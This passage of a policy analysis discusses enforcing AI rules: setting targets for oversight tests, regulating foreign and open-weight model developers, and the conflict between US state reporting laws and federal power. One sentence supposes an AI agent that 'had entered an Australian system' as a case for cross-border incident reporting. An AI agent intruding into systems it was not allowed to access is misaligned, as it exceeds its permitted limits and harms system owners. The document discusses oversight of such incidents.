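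The EU's AI Act does not require any of the four tests by name, but a regulator could ask for the results as evidence that oversight is effective. The regulator should avoid setting targets for those results. If the agency had to overturn 10% of flags, its officers could meet the target by clearing every tenth claimant without reading anything.

### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

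Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so other governments have to regulate companies whose staff and records are elsewhere. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, and providers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. The size of its market gives the EU leverage. Australia has a smaller market and less leverage, as the PM&C review acknowledges. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". That would give the regulator offices to visit and people to question, but a government seeking a company's investment may hesitate to fine it.

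A country's regulator can do little to a developer that has no customers, staff or assets there. Cooperation between governments would help, for example if the AI Office sent Australia a report about an agent that had entered an Australian system.

Enforcement is harder still for openly downloadable models, because after release the developer cannot see how others use them or switch off their copies. If a flaw emerges, a regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the model and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove it, but people who have already downloaded it will still have it. The reporting duty would therefore have to fall on businesses that run the model, and perhaps on the cloud companies that rent them computers. A criminal who runs it on a private machine will not report anything, so the government has to rely on reports from victims. The best time to enforce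 safeguards is before release, while one company still has the only copy.

### State rules and federal power

In the United States, the states have the reporting laws, but the federal government has most of the technical specialists and all the classified intelligence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a state duty stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down, for instance because it conflicts with a federal statute or places too heavy a burden on trade between states.

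Duplicate reports are the easier part of this conflict, because the state laws already let developers follow an approved federal rule instead. The greater danger is a period with no enforcer. If the FRONTIER Act overrode the state laws at once and Congress took a year to fund and staff the new Under Secretary's office, companies would have a duty to report, but nobody would be equipped to check on them. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal office can receive reports, and then letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rule.
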